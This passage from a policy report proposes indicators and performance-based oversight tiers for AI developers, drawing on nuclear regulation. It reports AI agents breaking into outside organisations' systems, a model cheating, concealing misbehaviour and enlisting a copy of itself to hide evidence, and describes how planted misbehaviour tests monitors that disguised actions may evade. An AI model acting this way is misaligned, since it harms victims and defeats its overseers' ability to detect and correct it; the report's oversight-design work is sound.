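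Some of these differences may have innocent causes, such as different settings, but readers usually can't check. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they grouped by model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test. Reports from outside evaluators are inconsistent too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes system cards that mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods.

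METR's evaluations for OpenAI and Anthropic may both be sound, but they addressed different questions, so they can't be used to judge which company was more careful. For OpenAI's Sol, METR tried to estimate a time horizon and reviewed information about incidents inside the company. Three months later, it had 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks chosen to show whether the model would greatly speed up Anthropic's research. METR (2026) explained that it wasn't checking whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

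The companies' internal data isn't comparable either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By contrast, even METR's lowest estimate for Sol implies success on about half of 11-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that test tasks exaggerate what agents can do because real work is messier. He made little use of Anthropic's data because he thought the company had published less detail than OpenAI and Google.

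The companies' promises are easier to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall.

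Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, which was one of the weakest areas and the one that matters most for thresholds. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable test. Several judged risk by comparison with competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy.

However, these grades are for documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They also involve the graders' judgement, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. The grades are a useful guide to how clearly each company commits itself, but they provide little evidence of whether its models have caused problems.

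### Can outsiders verify a threshold?

A dispute about Anthropic shows how hard it is to verify whether a developer has reached a threshold, even with good access. In its August risk report, the company stated that its models did not yet speed up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine that claim and gave it 11 weeks inside the company.

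METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. The figures differ mainly because METR included models Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

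METR also attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that number. On this estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Whether the threshold was crossed therefore depends on which models are included and whether acceleration from other causes counts. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it appeared to have been crossed, according to a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The index can't show whether it was crossed, because its interval runs from well below 2 to well above it.

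Readers also can't tell from METR's published report whether developers' safety data are comparable. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. In METR's evaluation of Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, although METR reported that the company's review hadn't changed any conclusions. METR warned the public not to treat that evaluation as formal oversight. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) indicator is easier to trust because its formula and data are public.

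### Incidents as data

Real incidents avoid some weaknesses of tests because they show what models did and whether anyone noticed. Two cases from 2026, one involving OpenAI and one involving Anthropic, have enough public dates for a partial comparison. The OpenAI dates come from its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage of it, and the Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

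| | OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | July 11–13 | From April |
| When the developer knew | July 20 | By July 30 |
| First public disclosure | July 16 | July 30 |
| Who disclosed it first | Hugging Face, the victim | Anthropic |

OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to establish that its own agents were probably responsible, and by then the victim had already gone public. Anthropic disclosed its earliest breach about three months or more after it happened. That delay includes both the time Anthropic took to notice the breach and the time it then took to tell the public, and separating them requires the date of discovery. The distinction matters because a company that is slow to notice needs better monitoring, while one that is slow to report may need a stricter deadline.

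OpenAI says every major AI company has found the same problem. If so, ranking the leading developers requires the same four facts about incidents at Google and Meta. A company with fewer known incidents may have safer models, or it may monitor them less closely or publish less of what it finds.

Incidents are also hard to count. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack could count as one incident, as 700, or as many more if each agent's actions are counted separately. Anthropic's breaches happened during tests that had been set up wrongly, so a shared definition would also have to specify whether such a breach counts against the model, the developer's staff or both. The nuclear industry has spent years deciding how to count similar borderline cases for reactor shutdowns.

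### Do more reports mean worse safety?

METR took it as a good sign that OpenAI had found its model Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and had told METR about it. METR reasoned that a company able to catch these problems would probably catch more dangerous ones too. If later models seemed to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Some incidents already suggested this, including Sol's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

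This argument could make any result look reassuring, because a high number of reports could be taken as a sign of good monitoring and a low number as a sign of good behaviour. To interpret the number, a regulator needs a separate estimate of how much misbehaviour the developer catches.

Suppose agents at two companies each take 10 unauthorised actions per million tasks. One company detects 80% of them and reports 8 per million, while the other detects 20% and reports 2. The company with better monitoring looks four times as bad. An outside evaluator could estimate each company's detection rate by feeding recorded examples of misbehaviour into its monitoring system and counting how many it flags. Dividing each reported rate by the detection rate would then give 10 per million for both companies (8 ÷ 0.8 and 2 ÷ 0.2).

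The drug company manager who slipped weak samples into routine testing used this same method. It works best for known kinds of misbehaviour. Monitoring systems will probably catch fewer of the actions a model has deliberately disguised, so the corrected rate is likely to be too low.

### Five possible indicators

A regulator that wanted comparable data could start with the measures below. They cover what models do, how quickly a company responds and whether it follows its own rules.

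| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | How a company could game it | What is missing today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions per million agent tasks | Confirmed actions outside an agent's permissions | Agent tasks attempted, in millions | Split work into smaller tasks, or monitor less | Shared definitions, and tested detection rates |
| Average time from discovery to report | Total days from the first internal alert to the report | Number of incidents | Put off calling an alert an incident | A common starting point |
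| Share of deployments tested as the framework requires | Deployments with every required test completed on time | All deployments the framework covers, including internal ones | Weaken the framework, or call a new model an update | Comparable frameworks, and a full list of internal deployments |
| Overdue fixes | Known safety faults past their repair date | All known safety faults not yet repaired | Set late dates, or close faults without repairing them | Shared grades of severity and deadlines |
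| Outside evaluators' disagreement with the developer | The developer's safety conclusions that evaluators reject | All the conclusions they examined | Hire lenient evaluators, or limit what they examine | A fixed set of questions, and freedom to publish |

The rate of unauthorised actions per task is the closest measure to the NRC's shutdown indicator, but its denominator is much less reliable. If a company's agents take 50 unauthorised actions in 10 million tasks, the rate is 5 per million. If the company divides the same work into five times as many tasks, the rate falls to 1 per million. The NRC's indicator uses hours, which a reactor operator can't subdivide. Counting hours of agent activity would stop companies from lowering the rate this way, but a faster model does more in an hour and so has more chances to go wrong.

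Time to report is easy to calculate from dates, and the reporting deadlines in recent laws give companies a reason to record them. Used alone, though, it gives companies an incentive not to look for incidents. If OpenAI's time to report were counted from July 20, it would leave out the week in which the company didn't know its agents were responsible. Publishing the time from event to discovery too would show that delay. The averages for both measures should include incidents that are still open, because otherwise the slowest cases won't count until they are over.

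The share of deployments properly tested is hard to compare between companies because each would be judged against its own rules. When Anthropic extended the interval between some of its tests from three months to six, tests that would have been late counted as on time. A company whose framework commits it only to tests it considers "appropriate" could score 100% every year. Companies' scores would be comparable only if a regulator set a minimum list of tests for all developers.

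The percentage of fixes that are overdue is the best candidate for a leading indicator. A company could lower it by recording many trivial faults, so it needs to be reported separately for each grade of severity. Someone also needs to check a sample of closed faults. The loose connections at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, for example, would have counted as repaired once staff closed the work order.

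The rate at which outside evaluators reject a developer's conclusions would have reflected the dispute over Anthropic's threshold, at least if METR had formally rejected the company's conclusion. A low rate could mean that the developer judges its models well or that its evaluators rarely challenge it. The rate would also be based on few cases. If an evaluator examines five conclusions in a year, one more rejection raises the rate by 20 percentage points, so a regulator will usually learn more from the reasons for each disagreement than from the rate.

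In its update on research acceleration, OpenAI argued that AI companies should be required to publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI development, and said it hoped for shared measures across the industry. Those indicators would mainly track capability. Data on unauthorised actions and overdue fixes would reveal more about a company's own failings, so companies have less reason to publish it voluntarily.

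### Too few firms, changing too fast

The NRC could define what counts as an unusual number of shutdowns because it had data from about a hundred reactors, most of which change little from year to year. Only 12 AI developers had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, far too few to show what is normal. Those 12 also differ far more than reactors do, since some offer agents to millions of people and others mainly sell models to businesses.

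AI developers do have one statistical advantage. Their models carry out so many tasks that a change in the failure rate can be detected quickly, whereas a doubling in one reactor's shutdowns might go unnoticed for years. If a company's agents attempt 20 million tasks a month and take 5 unauthorised actions per million, the company can expect about 100 a month, and the count would usually vary by chance between 80 and 120. If the true rate doubled, the count would rise to about 200, and the company would notice within a month.

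This works only if the actions are independent. When 700 agents join one attack, they add 700 to the count but are evidence of only one breakdown in control. Counting separate incidents avoids that distortion, but serious incidents are so rare that the regulator must again wait years for a reliable rate.

Rapid change also makes safety data hard to compare over time. Time horizons on METR's original tasks doubled about every four months, or eightfold in a year. If a company gives its agents tasks eight times as long, and the risk of an unauthorised action per hour of work stays the same, the rate of unauthorised actions per task will also rise about eightfold. The company would seem to have become much less safe, even though it had only given its agents longer tasks. A yearly average would mix the shorter and longer tasks.

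The most practical substitute for an industry norm is a company's own past record. At Davis-Besse, comparing leakage with its earlier level would have revealed a problem even though the leakage was within the legal limit. For AI, the evaluator would need to keep an older model available and run both models on the same tasks with the same monitoring. If both models' rates rise, the tasks or the monitoring have probably changed. If only the new model's rate rises, the model is the likelier cause. This comparison shows whether a company is getting better or worse, but not whether it was safe to begin with.

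A single evaluator could compare companies by running the same tasks on all their models at about the same time and applying one rule for cheating. It would have to keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly so that developers couldn't train their models on them. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposes a broader approach, in which METR would regularly assess the risk of each company losing control of its AI and combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. These assessments would rely on expert judgement, as the NRC's ratings did before 2000, but using the same assessors for every company would avoid one source of the regional differences the NRC later found.

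A regulator could also set limits based on the harm an event might cause, rather than on what is normal. The NRC did this for its upper thresholds for reactor shutdowns, using models that link shutdowns to the chance of core damage. No comparable model links the number of unauthorised actions to the chance of an AI catastrophe. For now, such limits make most sense for events serious enough that a single one deserves investigation, such as an agent breaking into another organisation's systems. A regulator doesn't need a rate or an industry average for those events, but it needs to hear about every case.

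## How could oversight of AI developers be tiered by performance?

A regulator could give every leading AI developer a fixed minimum level of inspection and intervene more when a developer's safety record got worse. No major proposal does quite this. The main ones base oversight on the capability of a developer's models or the computing power behind them, though several include parts that a performance-based system would need. The hardest problem is that a safety record gives useful warning only if a developer has small failures before a large one.

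### How close do existing proposals come?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, came closest to proposing this in August 2026. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks and examine every developer from the outset. Some federal staff would test models, and others would examine the company's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve permanently supervises the largest banks. ARI wants both because staff could learn from a model test that a developer ignored one of its own thresholds, and from an examination that nobody ran the test.

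Developers would also report every quarter on how far AI has automated their research, including the share of AI output that a person had checked, and would report any major change within four business days. A safety incident or a whistleblower could prompt an extra examination, and the findings could lead to stricter reporting duties. A developer's record would affect how closely the government watched it, but ARI sets no thresholds for stricter oversight and doesn't say how a developer could return to lighter reporting. Its plan has a strong baseline inspection and a kind of supplemental inspection, but nothing like the NRC's Action Matrix to connect them.

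*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how deeply the auditor looks.

| Level | What the auditor does | Estimated cost | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests one system for weeks or a few months, relying heavily on the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Undisclosed systems and deliberate concealment |
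| 2 | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests and interviewing staff | $1 million or more | Faults in areas it didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Has access to all models for years and can examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuously verifies software and hardware, using several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

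The paper recommends level 1 audits as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It considers the top two levels not yet feasible. A developer's level would depend mainly on how advanced its systems are and how much an error would matter, so a developer with a good record wouldn't get a lighter audit. But a regulator could tie the levels to performance, for example by requiring a level 2 audit of a developer that did badly under level 1.

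Schuett and colleagues favour starting with broad principles and adding specific rules as good practice becomes clearer. Until then, some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. They argue, in part, that regulators can judge a company's methods more easily than they can prescribe them. That helps a tiered system, because an inspector can check whether a fix worked without knowing the best way to make it. But a principle such as keeping risk "acceptable" is too vague for a threshold, so tiers would have to begin with the few things a regulator can already measure.

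Requiring approval before deployment is further from tiering by performance. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs. A developer would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would list requirements for the model, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a card setting the conditions for its use. Developers would go through the same steps whether their record was spotless or poor.

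*Certified Safe* supports this approach by citing the small number of deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010. That figure excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes because they happened abroad, but the FAA had approved the plane's design. Approval depends on regulators understanding what they approve, which is even harder with a new kind of AI model.

No prominent AI proposal appears to cite the Reactor Oversight Process by name. The closest link is in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, where Bennett calls the NRC's resident inspectors a powerful but somewhat misleading picture of AI regulation, because close supervision need not include working on site. Bennett puts more weight on access to information, continuous monitoring and staff who know one company well. These help a regulator learn about a company's problems, but the AI proposals are much less developed on what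 the regulator must do next, which the Action Matrix covers.

### An illustrative scheme

The scheme below is an illustration with invented numbers. It applies to companies because a new model has no safety record. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has similarly proposed that laws on frontier AI cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

Every developer has a permanent team of inspectors and reports to the regulator each quarter, however good its record. Four measurements can produce a warning sign.

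| Measurement | Who makes it | What counts as a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted misbehaviour that the developer's monitoring catches | Inspectors, using secret examples | Below 80% |
| Share of serious safety faults past their repair date | The developer, with inspectors checking a sample | Above 10% |
| Tests on the regulator's minimum list completed before anyone uses a model | The developer, with inspectors checking the results | Any test missed |
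| Unauthorised actions on a fixed set of tasks | Inspectors, running the old and new models together | The new model's rate is at least double |

None of these requires anyone to be harmed first. The scheme has a separate rule for serious incidents, in which an AI system acts without permission outside the developer's own systems or somebody steals a model. One such incident is enough to change the developer's tier.

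| Tier | What puts a developer there | What the developer must do | What the regulator does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | No warning signs | Report quarterly and fix its own faults | Baseline inspection | The head of the inspection team |
| 2. Closer inspection | One or two warning signs, or no record yet | Find the cause of each sign and submit a repair plan within 30 days | Looks for the same fault elsewhere and tests the repair | The head of the inspection team |
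| 3. Restricted | Three warning signs at once, one left open for 90 days, or a serious incident | Get consent before using a new model, even internally, and pay for an outside review of its safety culture | Investigates the causes itself and limits what the developer's agents may do | The agency's director of supervision |
| 4. Suspended | A second serious incident within a year, an incident the developer can't contain, or a knowingly false report | Stop training or using the models concerned | Issues an order, which a court can quickly review | The head of the agency |

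The official named in the table has five working days to confirm the tier, a deadline meant to prevent delays like those at Silicon Valley Bank. Officials can't change the tier, but they can depart from the prescribed response and must publish their reasons when they do.

If a developer reports a warning sign before an inspection or quarterly report would have revealed it, the sign doesn't count for 30 days. If a repair passes inspection in that time, the sign never counts. This credit doesn't apply to serious incidents.

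A developer moves down one tier at a time. It leaves Tier 4 when the agency head confirms that it has met every condition on a published list. To leave Tier 3, it must pass an inspection of its repairs and then go 90 days without a new warning sign. To leave Tier 2, it needs a full quarter with no open warning signs, or two quarters if it is new.

### One developer's year

Alder, an invented developer, begins the year in Tier 1. On February 10 its engineers report that the monitoring system misses agents that delete their own logs. They repair it, the repair passes inspection on March 5, and Alder stays in Tier 1.

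In April, inspectors feed 200 secret examples of misbehaviour into Alder's monitoring system, which flags 148 of them, or 74%. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this result, because if the examples are independent, a system that really catches 85% will score below 80% only about 2% of the time. Alder moves to Tier 2 on April 20. Its managers blame outdated examples, but inspectors then find a product whose logs never reach the monitoring system.

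Alder's next quarterly report, on July 6, shows that 6 of its 40 serious faults are overdue, which counts as a second warning sign. Four days later, an employee tells inspectors that staff are using a new model internally without two of the required tests. Alder now has three open warning signs, so the director of supervision moves it to Tier 3. Inspectors study the three problems together and discover that in the spring Alder transferred a third of its safety engineers to a product launch. A reactor with three White inputs no longer automatically gets a joint investigation like this.

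Alder completes the missing tests in July and finishes its overdue repairs in August. On September 30, its monitoring detects 184 of 200 new examples. After 90 days without another warning sign, Alder moves to Tier 2 on December 29. It can return to Tier 1 after a clean first quarter.

The scheme works in this story because the warning signs come before any serious incident. If one of Alder's agents had escaped in May, the company would still have been in Tier 2 and free to release new models. A regulator would need real data to know how often the signs come first.

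### Should a developer start in the lenient tier?

The scheme puts new developers in Tier 2 and makes them earn Tier 1. Starting everyone in Tier 1 would be cheaper, free inspectors to concentrate on companies with known problems, and let the regulator begin by cooperating, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

A company that nobody has examined can look the same as a safe one. Suppose there are five developers and one has poor controls. If baseline inspection has a 30% chance of exposing that developer each quarter, the developer has a 49% chance of remaining undetected after six months. If closer inspection of all five raises the quarterly chance to 60%, the chance of remaining undetected falls to 16%, but the four sound developers each undergo two quarters of closer inspection that they didn't need.

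That burden seems reasonable when a failure could be very serious. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that developers have weakened their safety commitments over the past year, which is a reason not to accept their assurances at the start. The two quarters also give inspectors a baseline for later comparisons.

Demanding requirements at the start could protect established companies from new competitors. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* warns against creating unnecessary barriers for startups or locking today's industry structure into law. A regulator can reduce this problem by covering only companies that train very large models, and by making today's leading developers earn Tier 1 too.

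### What if the first serious failure is a catastrophe?

A developer could stay in Tier 1 until its model helped someone make a biological weapon. Davis-Besse's Green ratings gave no warning either, and an AI developer might not get a second chance. Tracking more warning signs would help only if they were connected to the eventual failure.

Performance tiers need to build on capability tiers. A model's capability would determine the minimum safeguards. A developer's poor safety record could add to these, but a good record could never reduce them.

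| | Good record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Model below every dangerous capability threshold | Baseline inspection, with no consent needed before release | Closer inspection, then restrictions if problems continue |
| Model past a dangerous capability threshold | Full safeguards and approval before any use | Full safeguards and approval, with closer inspection and possible suspension |

The approval process in *Certified Safe* could set the minimum level of oversight for the most capable models. The NRC combines hazard and performance in a similar way.

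This arrangement weakens the reward for good performance because the developers of the most dangerous models would never get light oversight, though they could still earn fewer routine examinations. The arrangement also depends on knowing when a model has passed a threshold. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that people often discover a model's capabilities only after training it, which is why governments use computing power as a rough substitute. If the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in the dispute over Anthropic's research threshold, the regulator could apply the stricter minimum until the developer settles the question, although this would delay some safe models.

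### Can a quarterly record keep up?

If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 70% in three months. A developer's record from March may therefore describe much weaker models than the ones it is using in June. A model's behaviour can also change without any new training. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that giving a model a new tool or loosening a filter can make an audit's conclusions outdated.

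The regulator can collect different information at different intervals. Bennett notes that large banks give their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly proposes a yearly or half-yearly review of slow-changing matters such as management, a special review after a release or serious incident, and continuous automated checks on how systems behave. In the illustrative scheme, the regulator counts a missed test or serious incident immediately and waits for the quarterly report only to count overdue repairs.

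Even with faster data, finding out why Alder's three problems occurred might take weeks, during which its engineers could train another model. Tier 3 therefore requires consent before anyone uses a new model, so the developer can't move on to one while inspectors are still working. Even this requirement may fail if AI greatly speeds up its own development, because the minimum tests could become obsolete before the regulator revises them.

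### What can a regulator take away?

The NRC can revoke a reactor's licence, but US AI developers don't need a licence to train or release a model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) said in May that it was unclear what legal authority would let the president require companies to submit models for vetting. OpenAI has proposed compulsory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), CAISI couldn't block a release under that plan, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation missed its deadline.

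Tiers 1 and 2 could run on voluntary agreements, but Tiers 3 and 4 need something a developer would fear losing. ControlAI, a campaign group, favours a licensing process for models that use a lot of computing power. ARI would instead let senior officials order a 72-hour halt to a model's development or use. The order would continue if the government asked a court for an extension within those 72 hours, but the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold it.

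Belfield's alternative is to make access to the most advanced chips conditional on accepting oversight. The supply is easy to control because many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies. The threat of losing access would have less effect on a developer that already has enough chips, and it would fail if companies learned to train dangerous models with much less computing power.

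The prospect of losing government business is a weaker incentive. RAND outlines a programme that would authorise AI developers for federal use, so a developer with poor security could lose federal customers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) identifies another incentive in the US law that limits nuclear operators' liability for accidents. A similar limit could encourage AI developers to adopt strict standards voluntarily, but victims would bear any losses above it. ARI rejects any legal immunity in return for compliance.

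A law authorising suspension would be the most direct solution. Without one, a developer could leave the scheme by ending its voluntary agreement just as its record became alarming.

### Are there enough people to inspect?

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* reports agreement across the political spectrum that CAISI has too few staff and resources. CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that real enforcement is impossible if everyone able to audit AI systems works for the companies.

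The small number of leading AI developers makes government assessment easier. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five in the US and suggests that government assessments could be faster than creating a private auditing industry from nothing. A team of 20 at each developer would require about 100 inspectors, but the government would have to compete with those companies to hire them. ARI suggests using a national laboratory's special powers over hiring and pay.

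Tiers help an agency use its staff well, because it can send more inspectors to developers with worse records. They help much less if several developers' safety performance declines at once. The law could then require developers to hold back a new model until inspectors had finished, instead of allowing its release at a deadline. This would give companies a reason to support proper funding for the regulator.

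Access is a harder problem than numbers. *Certified Safe* lists unapproved internal use of models among the main enforcement problems, and an inspector can't assess a model that nobody has disclosed. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an auditor can expect to detect major hidden training runs only at level 3, with full access and a reliable account of how the company uses its computing power. The paper estimated that such audits might become feasible in early 2027 if investment began soon. Until then, the scheme would depend partly on employees to report what inspectors can't see.

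### Would strict tiers punish candour?

ARI would never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, but being moved to Tier 3 after one can still feel like a penalty. For example, Alder may lose months of sales waiting for consent to release its next model if it reports that an agent has broken into another company's systems.

Suppose Tier 3 would cost a developer $100 million and Tier 4 would cost it $500 million. If the developer reports a serious incident, it goes into Tier 3 and pays $100 million. If it hides the incident, it pays nothing unless someone finds out, in which case it goes into Tier 4. Reporting has the lower expected cost as long as the chance of discovery is above 20%.

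The chance of discovery is probably high if an agent enters another organisation's systems, because the victim may notice, as Hugging Face did. Theft of a model may be easier to hide. If the chance of discovery were 10%, Tier 4 would have to cost a developer more than $1 billion for honesty to be the less expensive choice. Inspectors and protected whistleblowers can raise the chance of discovery, which is better than continually increasing the penalties.

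For lesser problems, the 30-day credit removes most of the disadvantage of reporting. It could also lead a developer to make quick, superficial repairs, so inspectors need to test each repair with examples the developer hasn't seen.

### Will inspectors get too close?

The NRC began placing inspectors at nuclear plants as a trial in 1974, according to its *Resident Inspector Program*. Inspectors who work at one site for years learn things that visitors miss, but they may also come to share the managers' assumptions or hope to work for the company. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

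ARI would rotate examination teams and restrict staff moves between examiners and developers. If private examiners eventually took over some of the work, developers' fees would go through a fund run by the regulator, and no examiner could get more than a set share of its revenue from one company. ARI would also investigate large differences between two examiners' assessments of the same developer.

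One drawback of rotating supervisors is that each new team has to learn how the company works. New supervisors may also hesitate to overturn their predecessors' judgements, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. Fixed thresholds offer some protection, since an inspector who is too friendly with the company can't turn a score of 74% into a pass. But inspectors would still decide which faults were serious, so a second team needs to review a sample of their decisions.

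Regulatory capture can also go unnoticed when the paperwork is in order. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japanese nuclear officials and companies followed formal procedures while avoiding "uncomfortable knowledge". In the illustrative scheme, the planted examples are the best guard against this because they test the monitoring system without relying on the company's own documents about it.

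### Are reactors a poor analogy?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Several examine the NRC as a possible blueprint for an AI regulator. The works also point to large differences between the two technologies, including AI's rapid progress, the fact that it is software, and the lack of agreement about its risks. Kierans and colleagues nevertheless consider nuclear power the most direct parallel among the industries they studied, because AI and nuclear power could both cause accidents too large for any company to pay for. They compare AI with civilian reactors, which avoids some of the objections to comparing it with nuclear weapons.

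For performance tiers, the most important difference between a reactor and an AI model is that the model can be stolen and copied. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order an operator to shut down a reactor, but suspending an AI developer won't recover a stolen model. Every developer therefore needs strong safeguards against theft from the start, whatever its safety record.

AI regulators also have no equivalent of the NRC's risk models, so they can't copy its main method of grading faults.

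Other parts of the NRC's system depend less on physics. An AI regulator could still inspect companies with good records, publish its planned responses, check that repairs worked and set conditions for returning to lighter oversight. Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when it shows what won't transfer. Here the analogy suggests that an AI regulator should grade faults against written criteria, as the NRC does for emergency drills, and publish its reasons so that developers and outsiders can challenge them.
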